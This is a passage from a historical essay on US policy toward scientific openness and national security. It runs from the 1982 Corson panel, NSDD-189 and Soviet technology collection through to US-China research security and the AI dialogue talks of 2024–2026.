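The panel gave two other examples of research that should stay open. Work on monoclonal antibodies (identical antibodies that laboratories produce in quantity) was moving quickly and might soon have applications, but the panel saw no way for it to produce a significant military advance. The science behind aerodynamic design was obviously relevant to the military, but it had matured and was changing slowly.

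The criteria do not require proof that a similar technology has leaked before, which was sensible given how poor the evidence was. Applying them still takes judgement, because the panel did not say how many months count as "near-term" or how large an advantage is "significant", and it admitted that nobody could define the grey area precisely. Two honest officials could therefore reach different conclusions about the same laboratory, but they would at least be disagreeing about specific questions, such as whether a Japanese laboratory had the process, rather than about whether a subject sounded sensitive.

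### What the government could do in the grey area

If research met all four criteria but did not warrant classification, the panel would allow the government to impose two restrictions. The university would have to accept them in advance, in a research contract or another written agreement.

The agreement could bar citizens of named countries from taking a direct part in a government-funded project, but it could not keep them out of a building or classroom, because the panel thought the danger came from long immersion in a project rather than a casual look at the equipment. The government could also ask a university to report any attempt it learned of by these people to join similar work, even work the government was not funding, but the university would not have to monitor anyone.

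Corson gave the example of a visitor whose visa barred him from a particular kind of research. The university would not support him from the government-funded project's budget. If he then asked to join a privately funded project in the next laboratory for a long period, he would presumably be violating his visa, so the university could properly tell the government if asked.

The agreement could also require a researcher to send certain manuscripts to the government's contract officer when he submitted them to a journal. The officer would have 60 days to ask for changes but could not insist on them. The researcher and the university would keep the right to publish, although the government could still lawfully classify work it had paid for. The panel expected the researcher and the officer to settle almost all disagreements by talking. Corson added that the government would be "a powerful negotiator"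 because it could also cancel the contract.

These rules were much narrower than some of the demands officials had recently made. An agreement could have kept Nikolay Umnov, the Soviet robot specialist, off a sensitive government-funded project, but not out of the laboratory. The University of Minnesota would not have had to track Qi Yulu's visits to research facilities. Reviewing manuscripts at submission might also have prevented the confusion in San Diego, which happened after the panel finished deliberating. But the panel left the government free to refuse a visa or attach conditions to it, so officials could still impose many restrictions without a research contract.

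The panel also wanted the government to keep a regular count of the restrictions it imposed, because without one nobody could tell whether the grey area was staying small.

### Export rules and the critical-technologies list

The panel opposed using the export regulations, EAR and ITAR, to control government-funded grey-area research. More generally, it recommended that unclassified information available inside the United States be exempt from licensing. Americans had broad constitutional rights to share such information with one another, and the government had no practical way to stop it from then going abroad.

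This exemption could let sensitive research through, but the National Academies panel thought the danger was mostly hypothetical, because companies would protect commercially valuable research themselves and the government already funded most research of near-term military relevance. The panel also believed that scientists would cooperate if officials explained a genuine concern. The many scientists who had recently refused to cooperate had mostly objected to vague or sweeping demands.

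The panel wanted the 700-page draft of the Militarily Critical Technologies List cut drastically. It proposed removing four kinds of entry: technology that would not significantly improve Soviet defences soon, the science behind mature technologies, the science behind dual-use technologies that did not involve production processes, and harmless components of sensitive devices. The first three are roughly the opposites of the speed, use and advantage criteria. The panel did not propose removing items simply because they were available abroad, even though foreign availability was part of its complaint about the magnets. The Export Administration Act already discouraged controls on such items.

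Corson explained that the list had grown so long because conscientious people had taken military systems apart and written down everything that went into them. This showed what a weapon depended on, but it was a poor way to decide what to protect, because weapons also contain many ordinary things. Much of the list was also secret, so a company or professor could face heavy fines under rules derived from a document they were not allowed to read. Corson wanted "high walls around narrow areas", with the areas described in words everybody could understand.

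The panel also thought officials were treating Chinese visitors inconsistently. About 6,000 Chinese students were in the United States, and the government had encouraged them to come as part of its policy of improving relations. The panel believed that the Chinese military was much less able than the Soviet military to use advanced technology and was unlikely to cooperate with Soviet intelligence. Yet the State Department was asking universities to report on some of these students' activities. The panel recommended easing these procedures.

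The report offered this judgement about China as it was in 1982, and it did not study any country other than the Soviet Union in any depth. But it warned that technology transfer to developing countries might in time become as dangerous as leakage to the Soviet bloc. In remarks that CSIS, a Washington research institute, published after the attacks of September 2001, the panel's staff consultant, Mitchel Wallerstein, said he had forgotten that the panel had foreseen security threats from outside the Soviet bloc, an issue it had "simply noted".

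### Rebalancing the exchanges

The panel found very little evidence that exchanges had harmed national security, but it still wanted to change them. Its proposals dealt with each programme separately.

The US government had sharply reduced the joint projects set up under détente-era agreements. The National Academies panel reported that visits under these agreements had fallen by 75 percent by 1980. The government extended four of the agreements for five years in 1981, but after the crisis in Poland it decided not to renew those that expired in 1982. The panel wanted officials to judge each programme partly on its science instead of cutting them all for diplomatic reasons. Soviet researchers were strong in fields such as plasma physics and the physics of solids and liquids, and Americans had learned from them.

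In the interacademy exchange, the sending academy chose the participants, and the Soviet Academy did not always send its best people. The panel recommended that the host invite at least half of the visitors based on their publications and other evidence of ability. This would have given American scientists better colleagues and made it harder for Moscow to send someone mainly to collect information. The panel also wanted a clause allowing either side to cancel the programme if the other sent the wrong people or used it to gather intelligence.

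The panel was stricter with IREX, which still mostly exchanged Soviet scientists and engineers for American historians and social scientists. It proposed reserving a fixed share of places for scientific fields in which the two countries were about equal, and checking more carefully that Soviet nominees were genuine scholars. It also wanted a formal agreement to exclude all militarily sensitive fields.

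This last proposal fits poorly with the four criteria. The panel had said that a subject's obvious military significance was not enough to justify restricting research on it, but a ban on "militarily sensitive areas" could easily cover aerodynamics. One possible justification is that exchange students stayed for up to a year, long enough to acquire know-how. Reserving a share for scientific fields was also a kind of quota, and the universities had refused quotas in the 1960s because they thought the Soviet ministry would exploit them.

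The panel recommended that COMEX get a group of academic advisers, who could make up for some intelligence officers' unfamiliarity with research. The agencies also lacked people who could compare American and Soviet abilities in a given field. An official who was unsure about a visitor had a reason to refuse him, because that was the safe choice. Advisers could tell the official whether a project was unusual or already fully described in journals. They could also explain the government's concerns to other scientists, some of whom the six cleared members had found "totally insensitive" to national security.

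### The officials' objections

Before the panel reported, defence and commerce officials had made their case to it and in public. In a March 1982 speech quoted by the National Academies, Lawrence Brady, an assistant secretary of commerce, compared the KGB's network to "a gigantic vacuum cleaner" that sucked up formulas, blueprints and know-how. He thought the network exploited the open American press and universities' desire to stay free of government regulation. The panel agreed with much of what he said about Soviet collection but disagreed about the remedy, because most of the serious losses that worried him had occurred outside universities, where campus controls would not have prevented them.

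Intelligence officials also predicted that universities would become a bigger target, partly because collectors would turn to campuses as the government closed other channels. The panel replied that basic science would help the Soviet military only in the long run, by which time the Soviets could probably get the same knowledge elsewhere. The panel also thought the other channels were still too open for collectors to need a new one.

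The reply is convincing for basic science but not for production processes, where the panel itself expected useful know-how to emerge from universities. The panel therefore created the grey area for such work and accepted that the situation might need to be reconsidered.

The panel deliberately left officials without a veto in the 60-day review. An official could also object that this made the review too weak, since if a researcher ignored his concerns, the official would have to classify the work or let it appear. But a veto over unclassified papers would have amounted to classification without its formal rules, and officials could still classify a paper they thought was really dangerous.

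### The universities' objections

Universities had reasons to worry that the grey area would grow. The panel knew that some universities would object even to limited reporting on foreign visitors, and it did not expect universities to monitor anyone.

Researchers cannot always predict what they will find, so a contract might not cover an important result. Corson thought people could usually resolve such cases if they were already talking to each other, and gave cryptography as an example. Around 1978, a young Wisconsin academic tried to patent a cryptographic invention. He heard nothing for a long time, then received a postcard telling him his work was secret and he must not discuss it. After Admiral Inman and university representatives discussed such cases, cryptographers began voluntarily sending their papers to the National Security Agency at the same time as they sent them to publishers.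 By early 1983 they had submitted about fifty, and the agency had suggested changes to a couple.

The 60-day review was similar, except that a contract would make it compulsory. But the panel doubted that the voluntary system would succeed in most other fields. Cryptographers were few, they understood why their work mattered to the military, and the agency's staff knew the subject well enough to avoid needless objections. A contract officer reading a paper on semiconductors might not know that subject well enough, so the panel's confidence in friendly discussion depended on expertise that many agencies lacked.

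The other problem was that a contract officer might add unnecessary restrictions to stay out of trouble. Corson admitted that he had no good solution beyond clear policy from the top and better training. He also admitted, writing about the San Diego papers, that he did not know "how to protect against Pentagon intervention" by more senior officials.

Some critics thought the panel had accepted too much of the government's outlook. Harold Shapiro, a panel member and the president of the University of Michigan, supported every recommendation but added a comment, printed by the National Academies, that the panel had taken American defence policy and its general attitude to secrecy as given. He did not think these assumptions were self-evident in a nuclear age. Science for Peace observed that the panel had rejected much of the Pentagon's argument, but suspected that scientists were protesting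 less loudly because the Pentagon paid for so much research.

Frank Press, the Academy's president, warned in his covering letter that the government might not act on the panel's principles. President Reagan later cited the Corson report in NSDD-189, a directive on fundamental research. According to the Federation of American Scientists, however, Harold Relyea, who wrote a book on controls on scientific communication, thought the directive reflected the panel's advice imperfectly.

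## New evidence and a settled policy, 1983–1991

The Corson panel had to estimate Soviet gains from the American side, mainly by asking officials what leaks they had noticed. French intelligence already had a better source, an agent inside the KGB, and President Mitterrand of France had told President Reagan about him in the summer of 1981. The agent, Colonel Vladimir Vetrov, whom the French called "Farewell", was an engineer who evaluated the technology that KGB officers collected abroad. He photographed and handed over about 4,000 documents, including summary reports on what the collectors had sought, what they had obtained and what they still lacked.

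Weiss's *Duping the Soviets* is the fullest insider account. He had worked on technology policy at the National Security Council and read the files at the CIA. He had suspected since the early 1970s that Moscow had a master plan for acquiring Western technology, but had failed to persuade the officials who set intelligence priorities. The files proved him right, but he was not a neutral reader of them.

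According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Secrets Moved East* (1997), the CIA kept the files in its library under a code name and showed them to only a handful of officials, because Vetrov was still supplying more. Some of the people who briefed the Corson panel in 1982 may therefore not have known about them, and anyone who did had a strong reason to keep quiet. Vetrov's spying ended that year, when Soviet police arrested him for killing a man. The KGB later discovered that he had been a spy, and the Soviet authorities executed him in 1983.

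### Inside the shopping lists

The VPK, which coordinated Soviet military research, recorded each request for Western technology as a "requirement". Each entry described the item and listed the ministry that wanted it, the agencies assigned to obtain it and the money available. It often named the Western firm that had the item, and sometimes a person. The Office of the Secretary of Defense later published three examples. The radio ministry wanted technical documents on several IBM 370 computers, which the KGB was to get from IBM. Three ministries jointly wanted samples and documents for a cruise missile's computer memory, a request the VPK ranked as most critical. The electronics ministry wanted an American machine for testing memory chips. Soviet collectors obtained the tester, and copying its design saved engineers several hundred man-years of work.

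These lists were much better evidence than a visitor's odd behaviour in a library. They showed what Soviet engineers wanted, and the ministries' annual evaluations recorded what the engineers thought they had gained. But many of the people who handled the evaluations had a stake in them. Collectors wanted credit for their finds, and the Office of the Secretary of Defense acknowledged that Soviet managers tended to inflate savings to make themselves look important. The Pentagon still thought the savings it published were conservative, because they seemed to leave out capital costs.

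Even the success rate is uncertain. Weiss wrote that Line X, the KGB's technology-collecting branch, had met two-thirds to three-quarters of its requirements. The Pentagon reported that the whole VPK programme met about a third a year. The two figures may measure different things. If collectors met a third of the outstanding requests each year and the rest stayed on the list, they would have met 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70 percent, of the original requests after three years.

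Weiss also described how Line X had used the joint commissions of the détente years, which the Bucy task force had worried about but not studied. In one agricultural delegation of 100, about a third were known or suspected intelligence officers. A guest at Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. A group of senior Soviet computer and electronics specialists got visas to visit a small watch company on Long Island, then asked, three days before arriving, to see nearly every American computer and semiconductor firm, too late for the Defense Department to object. These stories show that delegations gave cover for collection, although Weiss did not connect any of them to a weapon.

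The lists also gave the United States an alternative to restricting access. In January 1982 Weiss proposed to CIA director William Casey that the United States supply Line X with some of the items it wanted, altered to work at first and fail later. By his account, doctored chips got into Soviet military equipment and flawed turbines were installed on a gas pipeline. He was describing the success of his own idea, so his claims need independent support. Allied governments also expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources, which he thought wrecked Line X in Europe. Both measures targeted the Soviet collectors and required no action from universities.

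### What the Pentagon published in 1985

In September 1985 the Defense Department released an update of the CIA's 1982 study of Soviet acquisition. The update did not name Vetrov and attributed its information only to the United States and its allies. *Balancing the National Interest*, the National Academies' 1987 study of export controls, stated that the update documented the information in the Farewell papers. The CIA probably helped write the update. In *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, the agency's head of analysis sent a copy and remarked that the recipient might find "the graphics and style familiar".

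Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, told reporters that the United States was subsidising the Soviet military build-up and that the Soviets were advancing their programmes by several years. According to the update, Western technology benefited virtually every Soviet military research project, more than 5,000 a year. The Los Angeles Times (1985) printed Weinberger's breakdown, which shows how varied these benefits were.

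| Benefit to the project | Share | Out of 5,000 projects |
|---|---|---|
| Technical level raised | 66% | 3,300 |
| Research stages dropped or shortened | 27% | 1,350 |
| New project started | 5% | 250 |
| Approach changed | 2% | 100 |

Two-thirds of the projects improved by an unstated amount. The new and redirected projects, which the Office of the Secretary of Defense regarded as the most important, made up 7 percent. Documents on the fire-control radar of the American F-18 fighter were among the most valuable single acquisitions. The Soviets estimated that these documents saved them about five years in developing a similar radar, as well as research that would have cost $55 million in the United States.

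The Pentagon found that the Soviets still took about as long as before to field an advanced weapon, despite their savings in research. They used what they acquired to make the weapon better, or to free money and engineers for other projects. Western help could therefore reduce the American lead in quality even if it didn't bring a particular missile into service sooner.

The update also contradicted the Bucy report's advice to concentrate export controls on know-how and loosen them on products. Most VPK requirements for "technology" appeared to be for hardware alone. Soviet engineers copied single samples, and a separate programme run by the trade ministry and the intelligence services bought production machinery in bulk, often through dummy firms. Over about ten years, this programme acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of equipment for making microelectronics. The Pentagon believed these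 machines had helped cut the Western lead in microelectronics from ten or twelve years to between four and six. It concluded that protecting dual-use products was as important as protecting the know-how behind them.

Officials who saw the evidence drew different conclusions. Kenneth deGraffenreid, who studied the files at the National Security Council, recalled that the FBI thought people were overstating the losses. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that technology experts in the Defense Department opposed further curbs on openness because they expected the curbs to slow American weapons work.

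### Universities and conferences in the Soviet records

Soviet collection lists named about 20 American academic centres in the late 1970s and more than 60 by the early 1980s. This supports intelligence officials' earlier warning to the Corson panel that collectors were turning to campuses. The lists named the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for subjects including strong alloys, high-speed aerodynamics and lasers. Most requests for university material were for applied technology and engineering, not fundamental research.

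A request is only the first of the four steps the Corson panel had described, and the number of universities on a list does not show what anyone obtained from them. The Office of the Secretary of Defense also compared the number of military requests naming certain universities with the number of Soviet-bloc scientists there whose backgrounds matched the requests, and found a rough correlation. But large technical universities attract both foreign engineers and foreign spies, so MIT would probably have ranked high on both counts even if no visitor had been told to collect anything. The Pentagon conceded that it had little data showing that particular scientists had been ordered to collect information for military projects.

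The Pentagon called three organisations overt and academic-related collectors: the Soviet Academy of Sciences, the State Committee for Science and Technology (GKNT) and a committee for foreign economic relations. The best figures on outcomes show that together they satisfied about 20 percent of the requirements the programme fully met, but only about 5 percent of those the Soviets judged most significant.

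Those percentages represent small numbers. Soviet collectors fully met a little over 3,500 requirements worldwide in 1976–80, and the Soviets rated 5 to 10 percent of them, or roughly 175 to 350, as most significant. If the three organisations' 5 percent share held in those years, they accounted for between 9 and 18 of these.

Exchanges could have been responsible for fewer finds than the three organisations made, because the organisations also worked through business meetings and other open contacts all over the world. The Pentagon did not say which of their finds came from visits to American laboratories. Exchanges could also have been responsible for more, because the KGB sometimes placed its own officers in academic exchanges, and anything they brought home would have counted towards the intelligence services' 90 percent. Inman's 70 percent figure had the same problem.

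Conferences provide clearer evidence that open science had helped the Soviet military. The VPK programme had identified at least 35 conferences worldwide as possible sources, and the Soviets counted some of what they obtained there among their most significant acquisitions. The most useful was an international radar conference, from which the GRU brought back improved circuit designs for satellite radars. The KGB collected information at a conference on integrated optics that helped with fibre-optic communications. At another conference, the Soviets found possible ways to make solar cells for spacecraft cheaper.

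Soviet officials estimated that the conferences whose results the Pentagon described saved about 100 man-years of research. The F-18 radar documents alone probably saved more than a thousand. Both numbers come from officials with a reason to exaggerate, but they presumably would have done so in both cases, so the comparison is more reliable than either number.

The intelligence agencies had been unable to give the Corson panel this kind of specific evidence against open scientific communication. Soviet engineers had put openly presented research to military use and considered it important. But Soviet records, as well as the failure of American agencies to find damage, now supported the panel's broader judgement that far less of importance leaked through science than through espionage and illegal trade.

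The conference cases, however, are a poor argument for barring Soviet scientists from attending. The material was available to everyone who attended, and in the radar case the Soviets were using conference documents. About 90 percent of the roughly 100,000 documents Moscow acquired each year were unclassified, including many from NASA and from a Commerce Department service that sold technical reports to the public. The Pentagon considered removing sensitive government reports from public databases, but admitted that this might hold back American research too.

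### National Security Decision Directive 189

Reagan signed NSDD-189, a directive on scientific information, in the same month that the Pentagon published its update. The directive is dated 21 September 1985, and the White House (1985) announced it on 27 September in response to widespread concern that attempts to stop sensitive technology from leaking would also stop scientists from exchanging ideas. The administration had already had Vetrov's documents for about four years, so it knew what the Soviets were doing when it chose openness.

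The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) covers fundamental research that the federal government funds at colleges, universities and laboratories. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. It distinguishes this from proprietary research and from industrial development, design, production and product use, whose results are ordinarily restricted for commercial or security reasons.

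The results of fundamental research were to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control, the government was to use classification. Before funding a project, an agency had to decide whether to classify it, and it then had to review its projects periodically. It could not restrict how researchers conducted or reported unclassified fundamental research, except as US statutes provided.

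The directive cited the Corson panel's conclusion that universities and open communication had contributed little to Soviet gains. It also called university and federal research "a small but significant target" of Eastern-bloc collectors and warned that the problem might worsen as government, universities and industry worked more closely together.

NSDD-189 did not adopt the panel's grey area, in which a contract could impose limited restrictions on unclassified work. Government-funded fundamental research was either classified or unrestricted, except where a statute provided otherwise. This rule was easier for universities to administer, and it removed the risk that the grey area would grow. But an official worried about a semiconductor project now had to choose between classifying it and leaving it unrestricted.

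The definition also depends on what each field normally publishes. Two laboratories could study the same manufacturing process, and only the one whose field usually published such work would be protected. Applied research could qualify too, although the Soviets' requests to universities were mostly for applied technology. If a university agreed to let a sponsor withhold its results, the work might no longer count as fundamental, because it would not ordinarily be published.

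Lewis Branscomb, IBM's chief scientist, welcomed the directive in *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, published in Physics Today. He credited the Corson panel and Richard Perle, a Pentagon official whose understanding of scientists' difficulties had removed "a major source of rancor". He noted that agencies could still restrict research in two ways. They could classify a project, which was a clear process and would lead many universities to turn the project down, or they could use statutes, including those behind the export regulations, to control unclassified information. The Commerce Department was then redrafting its rules on research, and Branscomb urged scientists to keep watch.

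Others were more suspicious. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reported that academics were relieved, but it found a loophole in the directive and in the accompanying memorandum to cabinet officers. It warned that the administration was "once again shaking the reins of control" through this loophole, which was probably the same as Branscomb's second route. NSDD-189 gave no foreign scientist a right to a visa. It also left in place the export statutes behind many of the universities' earlier complaints, so an official could still have told Minnesota what Qi Yulu was allowed to study, provided the official could cite a statute authorizing it.

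The policy nevertheless lasted. Later administrations reaffirmed it, and classification remained the government's stated means of controlling fundamental research that it paid for.

### Geneva and the demand for reciprocity

Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, met in Geneva in November 1985 and signed an agreement on cultural, educational and scientific exchanges. It revived the general agreement that had lapsed after the invasion of Afghanistan. The two governments had already renewed several détente-era agreements, including those on the environment, medicine, agriculture, the oceans and atomic energy. They were also discussing a very large joint project on nuclear fusion. Reagan himself wanted much bigger exchanges of high-school and college students.

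In January 1986, the Heritage Foundation responded with *U.S.-Soviet Academic Exchanges No Longer Should Favor Moscow*. The foundation's archive lists the paper under Phillips (1986), but Mikhail Tsypkin, who had a doctorate in Soviet studies, signed it. Tsypkin wanted to keep the exchanges because he thought the United States benefited from having specialists who knew Soviet life at first hand. But he feared that American agencies would read the summit as an order to encourage exchanges whatever the consequences.

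His concern about the agencies had some basis. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union had sent almost 1,000 visitors a year under the agreements that American departments ran. Tsypkin wrote that these departments had not always insisted on full details in advance, which made it almost impossible for the intelligence agencies to review the visitors. IREX got such details early and published its lists of participants.

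Tsypkin recommended several changes:

- A bipartisan committee would report to Congress every year on all government-funded exchanges, and publish an unclassified version.
- The government would carry out a risk assessment before starting any new scientific programme, with help from Soviet scientists who had emigrated.
- The Defense Department would review every participant in a government-funded exchange, and COMEX could overrule the agency running it.
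- The United States would admit Soviet scientists only in proportion to the American specialists on contemporary Soviet politics who could work in the Soviet Union without obstruction.

The last proposal, Tsypkin's version of strict reciprocity, addressed the oldest grievance about the exchanges. Some evidence supported it. When the State Department became more selective about Soviet scientists in the early 1980s, IREX was able to place more Americans working on current Soviet affairs, and Tsypkin thought the selectivity was perhaps the reason.

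A ratio, however, is a crude protection against technology transfer. One Soviet engineer in a chip laboratory could learn more of military value than fifty mathematicians, and giving an American political scientist access to a Moscow archive would not reduce that loss. Reciprocity makes an exchange fairer, but judging its risk requires assessing what a particular visit might give away. Tsypkin wanted both reciprocity and risk assessment, but left the criteria for judging risk to his proposed committee, which could have used the four that the Corson panel had published.

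He also misread his best new evidence, which he cited from the Pentagon's update. He wrote that the Soviets had obtained information on composite materials for missiles, sonar and lasers through scientific exchanges with the United States. The update attributed these acquisitions to the worldwide work of the three overt and academic-related collectors, and did not say that exchange visitors had obtained them.

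His account of visitors' backgrounds is also hard for officials to use. He counted eleven scientists whom the Moscow Institute of Engineering Physics had sent in about a decade, and regarded the institute's military work as a warning sign. But he also argued that the Soviets deliberately sent people with no apparent experience of weapons. If a military background and the lack of one are both suspicious, an official can learn little from either and would do better to look at the project the visitor wants to join.

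### What export controls cost

The Academy's 1987 study, led by Lew Allen, a former Air Force chief of staff, supplied some of the cost data that the Corson panel had found missing. It estimated that national-security export controls directly cost the American economy about $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985. Including wider economic effects, the loss was about $17 billion. Much of the direct cost came from lost sales to other Western countries, whose companies could buy elsewhere with fewer formalities. The study recommended much freer trade among countries with common controls.

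The National Academies study also reported, based on the Farewell papers, that about 70 percent of the items the Soviets acquired in the West were subject to export controls, by Soviet estimates. The controls therefore covered much of what the Soviets wanted but failed to keep it from them. Stopping the use of dummy firms and false licences to move the goods might have fixed this, but adding more items to the control lists would not have.

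The Pentagon estimated that part of the Soviets' acquisitions saved them about $640 million in 1980. That figure can't be weighed directly against the $9.3 billion, because the Soviets made those savings while controls were in force, and nobody knows how much more they would have saved without them. Research budgets also don't measure a weapon's value to one country or its danger to another. The study's figures show that controls had a substantial cost, which officials had been able to ignore when they refused a licence. The figures don't cover what science lost when speakers withdrew papers or universities turned visitors away.

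### Accounts from the other side

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Alexei Brudno, a Soviet mathematician and software specialist, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the authorities usually let scientists travel abroad only if they agreed to help the KGB collect intelligence. He said a panel of experts, who often did not introduce themselves, questioned each scientist on his return. He added that Western scientists had sometimes shown Soviet colleagues papers they would not have given to competitors in NATO countries.

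Brudno's account supports the Corson panel's advice to assume that nearly all Soviet technical visitors had instructions. But it is one man's recollection, and it describes what travellers had to do, not how useful their reports were. A mathematician could satisfy his questioners with a conference programme and some gossip. Stanislav Levchenko, a former KGB officer, recalled in the same magazine that the 25 Line X officers in Tokyo, who were full-time collectors, sent Moscow a ton of samples and documents every two weeks.

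Other testimony suggests that the Soviets had trouble using this material. Roald Sagdeev, Gorbachev's former science adviser, wrote in 1994 that the country had been 15 years behind the West in computers and microelectronics and had no supercomputer of its own. Weiss cited him to show that Line X had not closed the gap. Sagdeev's figure is far larger than the Pentagon's 1985 estimate of four to six years. They may have been measuring different things, since a country can produce a few advanced chips for missiles long before its factories can make good computers in quantity. But if Sagdeev was roughly right, buying thousands of machines and copying American circuits had helped Soviet industry much less than Washington feared. The Bucy task force would have expected this result when a country received equipment without being taught how to use it.

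The American gains are harder to document. Glenn Schweitzer, who had long worked on the Academy's programmes with Moscow, stresses personal ties in the National Research Council's 2004 history of the interacademy exchange. When the Soviet Union broke up, American scientists already knew colleagues they could work with on problems such as keeping nuclear material secure. That was an advantage, though an insider's history cannot show how much longer the work would have taken among strangers.

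### Two students at Columbia

Supporters of the exchanges often point to the first Soviet group at Columbia University, in 1958–59. It included Aleksandr Yakovlev, a Communist Party official who studied the politics of Roosevelt's New Deal. In the 1980s he became a close adviser to Gorbachev and a chief author of glasnost, the policy of greater openness. The same group included Oleg Kalugin, a young KGB officer who studied journalism and later became a general in charge of foreign counterintelligence.

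Kalugin was the kind of visitor Wylie had warned about. In his memoirs he described meeting a Russian-born engineer in New York who worked for Thiokol, a maker of rocket fuel, and who passed him information about solid fuel. This is a more direct link between an exchange student and weapons technology than any the Corson panel reported. But the information came from an employee who chose to betray his company, not from Kalugin's journalism classes at Columbia. The State Department screened Soviet nominees mostly by field of study, a test Kalugin would have passed easily, so catching him was a job for counterintelligence.

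He later turned against the KGB, criticised it publicly in 1990, and called the exchanges a Trojan horse that had helped to erode the Soviet system. His career can therefore support either side of the argument, depending on whether one includes these later events.

Yakovlev's case is more famous, but it is doubtful that his year in New York made him a reformer. After returning home he wrote books that were fiercely critical of the United States. He also spent ten years as ambassador to Canada before joining Gorbachev's circle, and he had watched the Soviet system from inside for his whole working life. Either experience could have turned him toward reform. More than 1,700 Soviet scholars came to the United States between 1958 and 1983 through IREX and its predecessor, and people remember Yakovlev because of what he became. Measuring the exchange's effect on its participants would require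 following many of them, along with similar people who applied or were considered but stayed at home. The Soviet ministry chose its nominees in private, often without their applying, so even the list of those who stayed at home would be hard to reconstruct.

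## From Cold War research rules to AI talks with China, 1999–2026

In 1982 the Corson panel thought the Chinese military was much less able than the Soviet military to use advanced technology. By the late 1990s many members of Congress were more worried about China. In May 1999 a House committee led by Christopher Cox, a California Republican, published a declassified version of its report on China, alleging that Chinese spies had stolen design information on the most advanced American nuclear warheads. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, led by the former senator Warren Rudman, then criticised security at the nuclear weapons laboratories.

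Congress restricted visits to those laboratories by people from countries it considered sensitive, and the Energy Department gave more of its staff lie-detector tests. Congress had also moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's export rules to ITAR, the stricter rules for arms, effective March 1999. University scientists who built research satellites then found they might need a licence to discuss their work with foreign students. President Reagan's directive on open research, NSDD-189, did not protect them because it allowed restrictions set by statute.

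Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who had served on the Corson panel, objected in *National security and scientific communication*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2000. He pointed out that none of the recent reports had claimed that foreigners at American universities were involved in the alleged breaches. Yet the government's response affected American science in general. Panofsky accepted that the country needed some restrictions, but thought its security came mostly from what its scientists had achieved in a free environment. He argued that they had made mistakes in the open and corrected them quickly because others could criticise them.

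This was the Corson panel's "security by accomplishment" applied to a new adversary. But Panofsky's point about universities was weaker than the panel's. The panel had asked intelligence officials directly about losses from campuses, while the 1999 investigators looked mostly at weapons laboratories and satellite companies, so their silence about universities was not much evidence that nothing had leaked from campuses.

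### From visitors to disclosure

After the attacks of September 2001, universities feared new limits on unclassified research that terrorists might use. On 1 November, Condoleezza Rice, President Bush's national security adviser, wrote to Harold Brown, the former Secretary of Defense, that NSDD-189 "shall remain in effect" while the administration reviewed its export controls. Rice left the directive unchanged, including its exception for statutes.

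The next important review, which was about China, came from JASON, a group of independent scientists that advises the government. The National Science Foundation had asked it how to protect fundamental research while keeping it open. In its December 2019 report, JASON supported the old distinction between classified and open research and advised against new controls on unclassified fundamental work. It was more concerned about researchers who hid commitments abroad, such as a second post at a Chinese university or a contract with a Chinese recruitment programme, than about what visitors might see in a laboratory. JASON wanted universities and funding agencies to treat such concealment as a breach of research integrity. It also found that the scale of the problem was still poorly defined, much the same complaint the Corson panel had made 37 years earlier.

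By 2026 American research-security rules relied largely on disclosure. NSPM-33, a presidential memorandum issued in January 2021, directed federal agencies to make applicants report their foreign posts and funding. It also required universities receiving more than $50 million a year in federal research money to run research-security programmes. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 barred people in "malign" foreign recruitment programmes from federal research awards.

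The government could use these rules to catch a scientist who lied about a Chinese salary, but not to decide what an honest visitor may learn. It still used visas to control that. In May 2020 President Trump barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that help the Chinese military use civilian technology. COMEX had reviewed the project and itinerary of each Soviet visitor it was worried about. The 2020 order relied mainly on where the applicant had studied or worked, which is easier to check but is a weaker guide to what a particular visit would give away.

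When the United States and China renewed their general 1979 agreement on science and technology in December 2024, they also limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies. They have discussed AI in separate talks.

### Geneva, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans came mainly from the National Security Council and the State Department, and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese side. According to the two governments' separate accounts, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and announced no second meeting.

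President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that November that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's Czech news report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The commitment was narrow, and neither country had shown any wish to let a computer launch its missiles. But both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting, so each could later cite the other's statement.

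### The September 2026 agreement

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Trump and Xi agreed to start a new round of AI safety talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. After that agreement, their officials first discussed AI in September, at trade negotiations in the United States just before Xi's visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". China's commerce ministry described them as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The earlier Geneva meeting had taken place outside that mechanism.

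The change of forum also put different officials in charge. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the September dialogue, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Both men were also negotiating over tariffs and investment.

The White House announced the results in a fact sheet late on 25 September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes its main terms. *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (China Daily, 2026) gives the Chinese foreign ministry's version, which is close in substance.

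| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To meet on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

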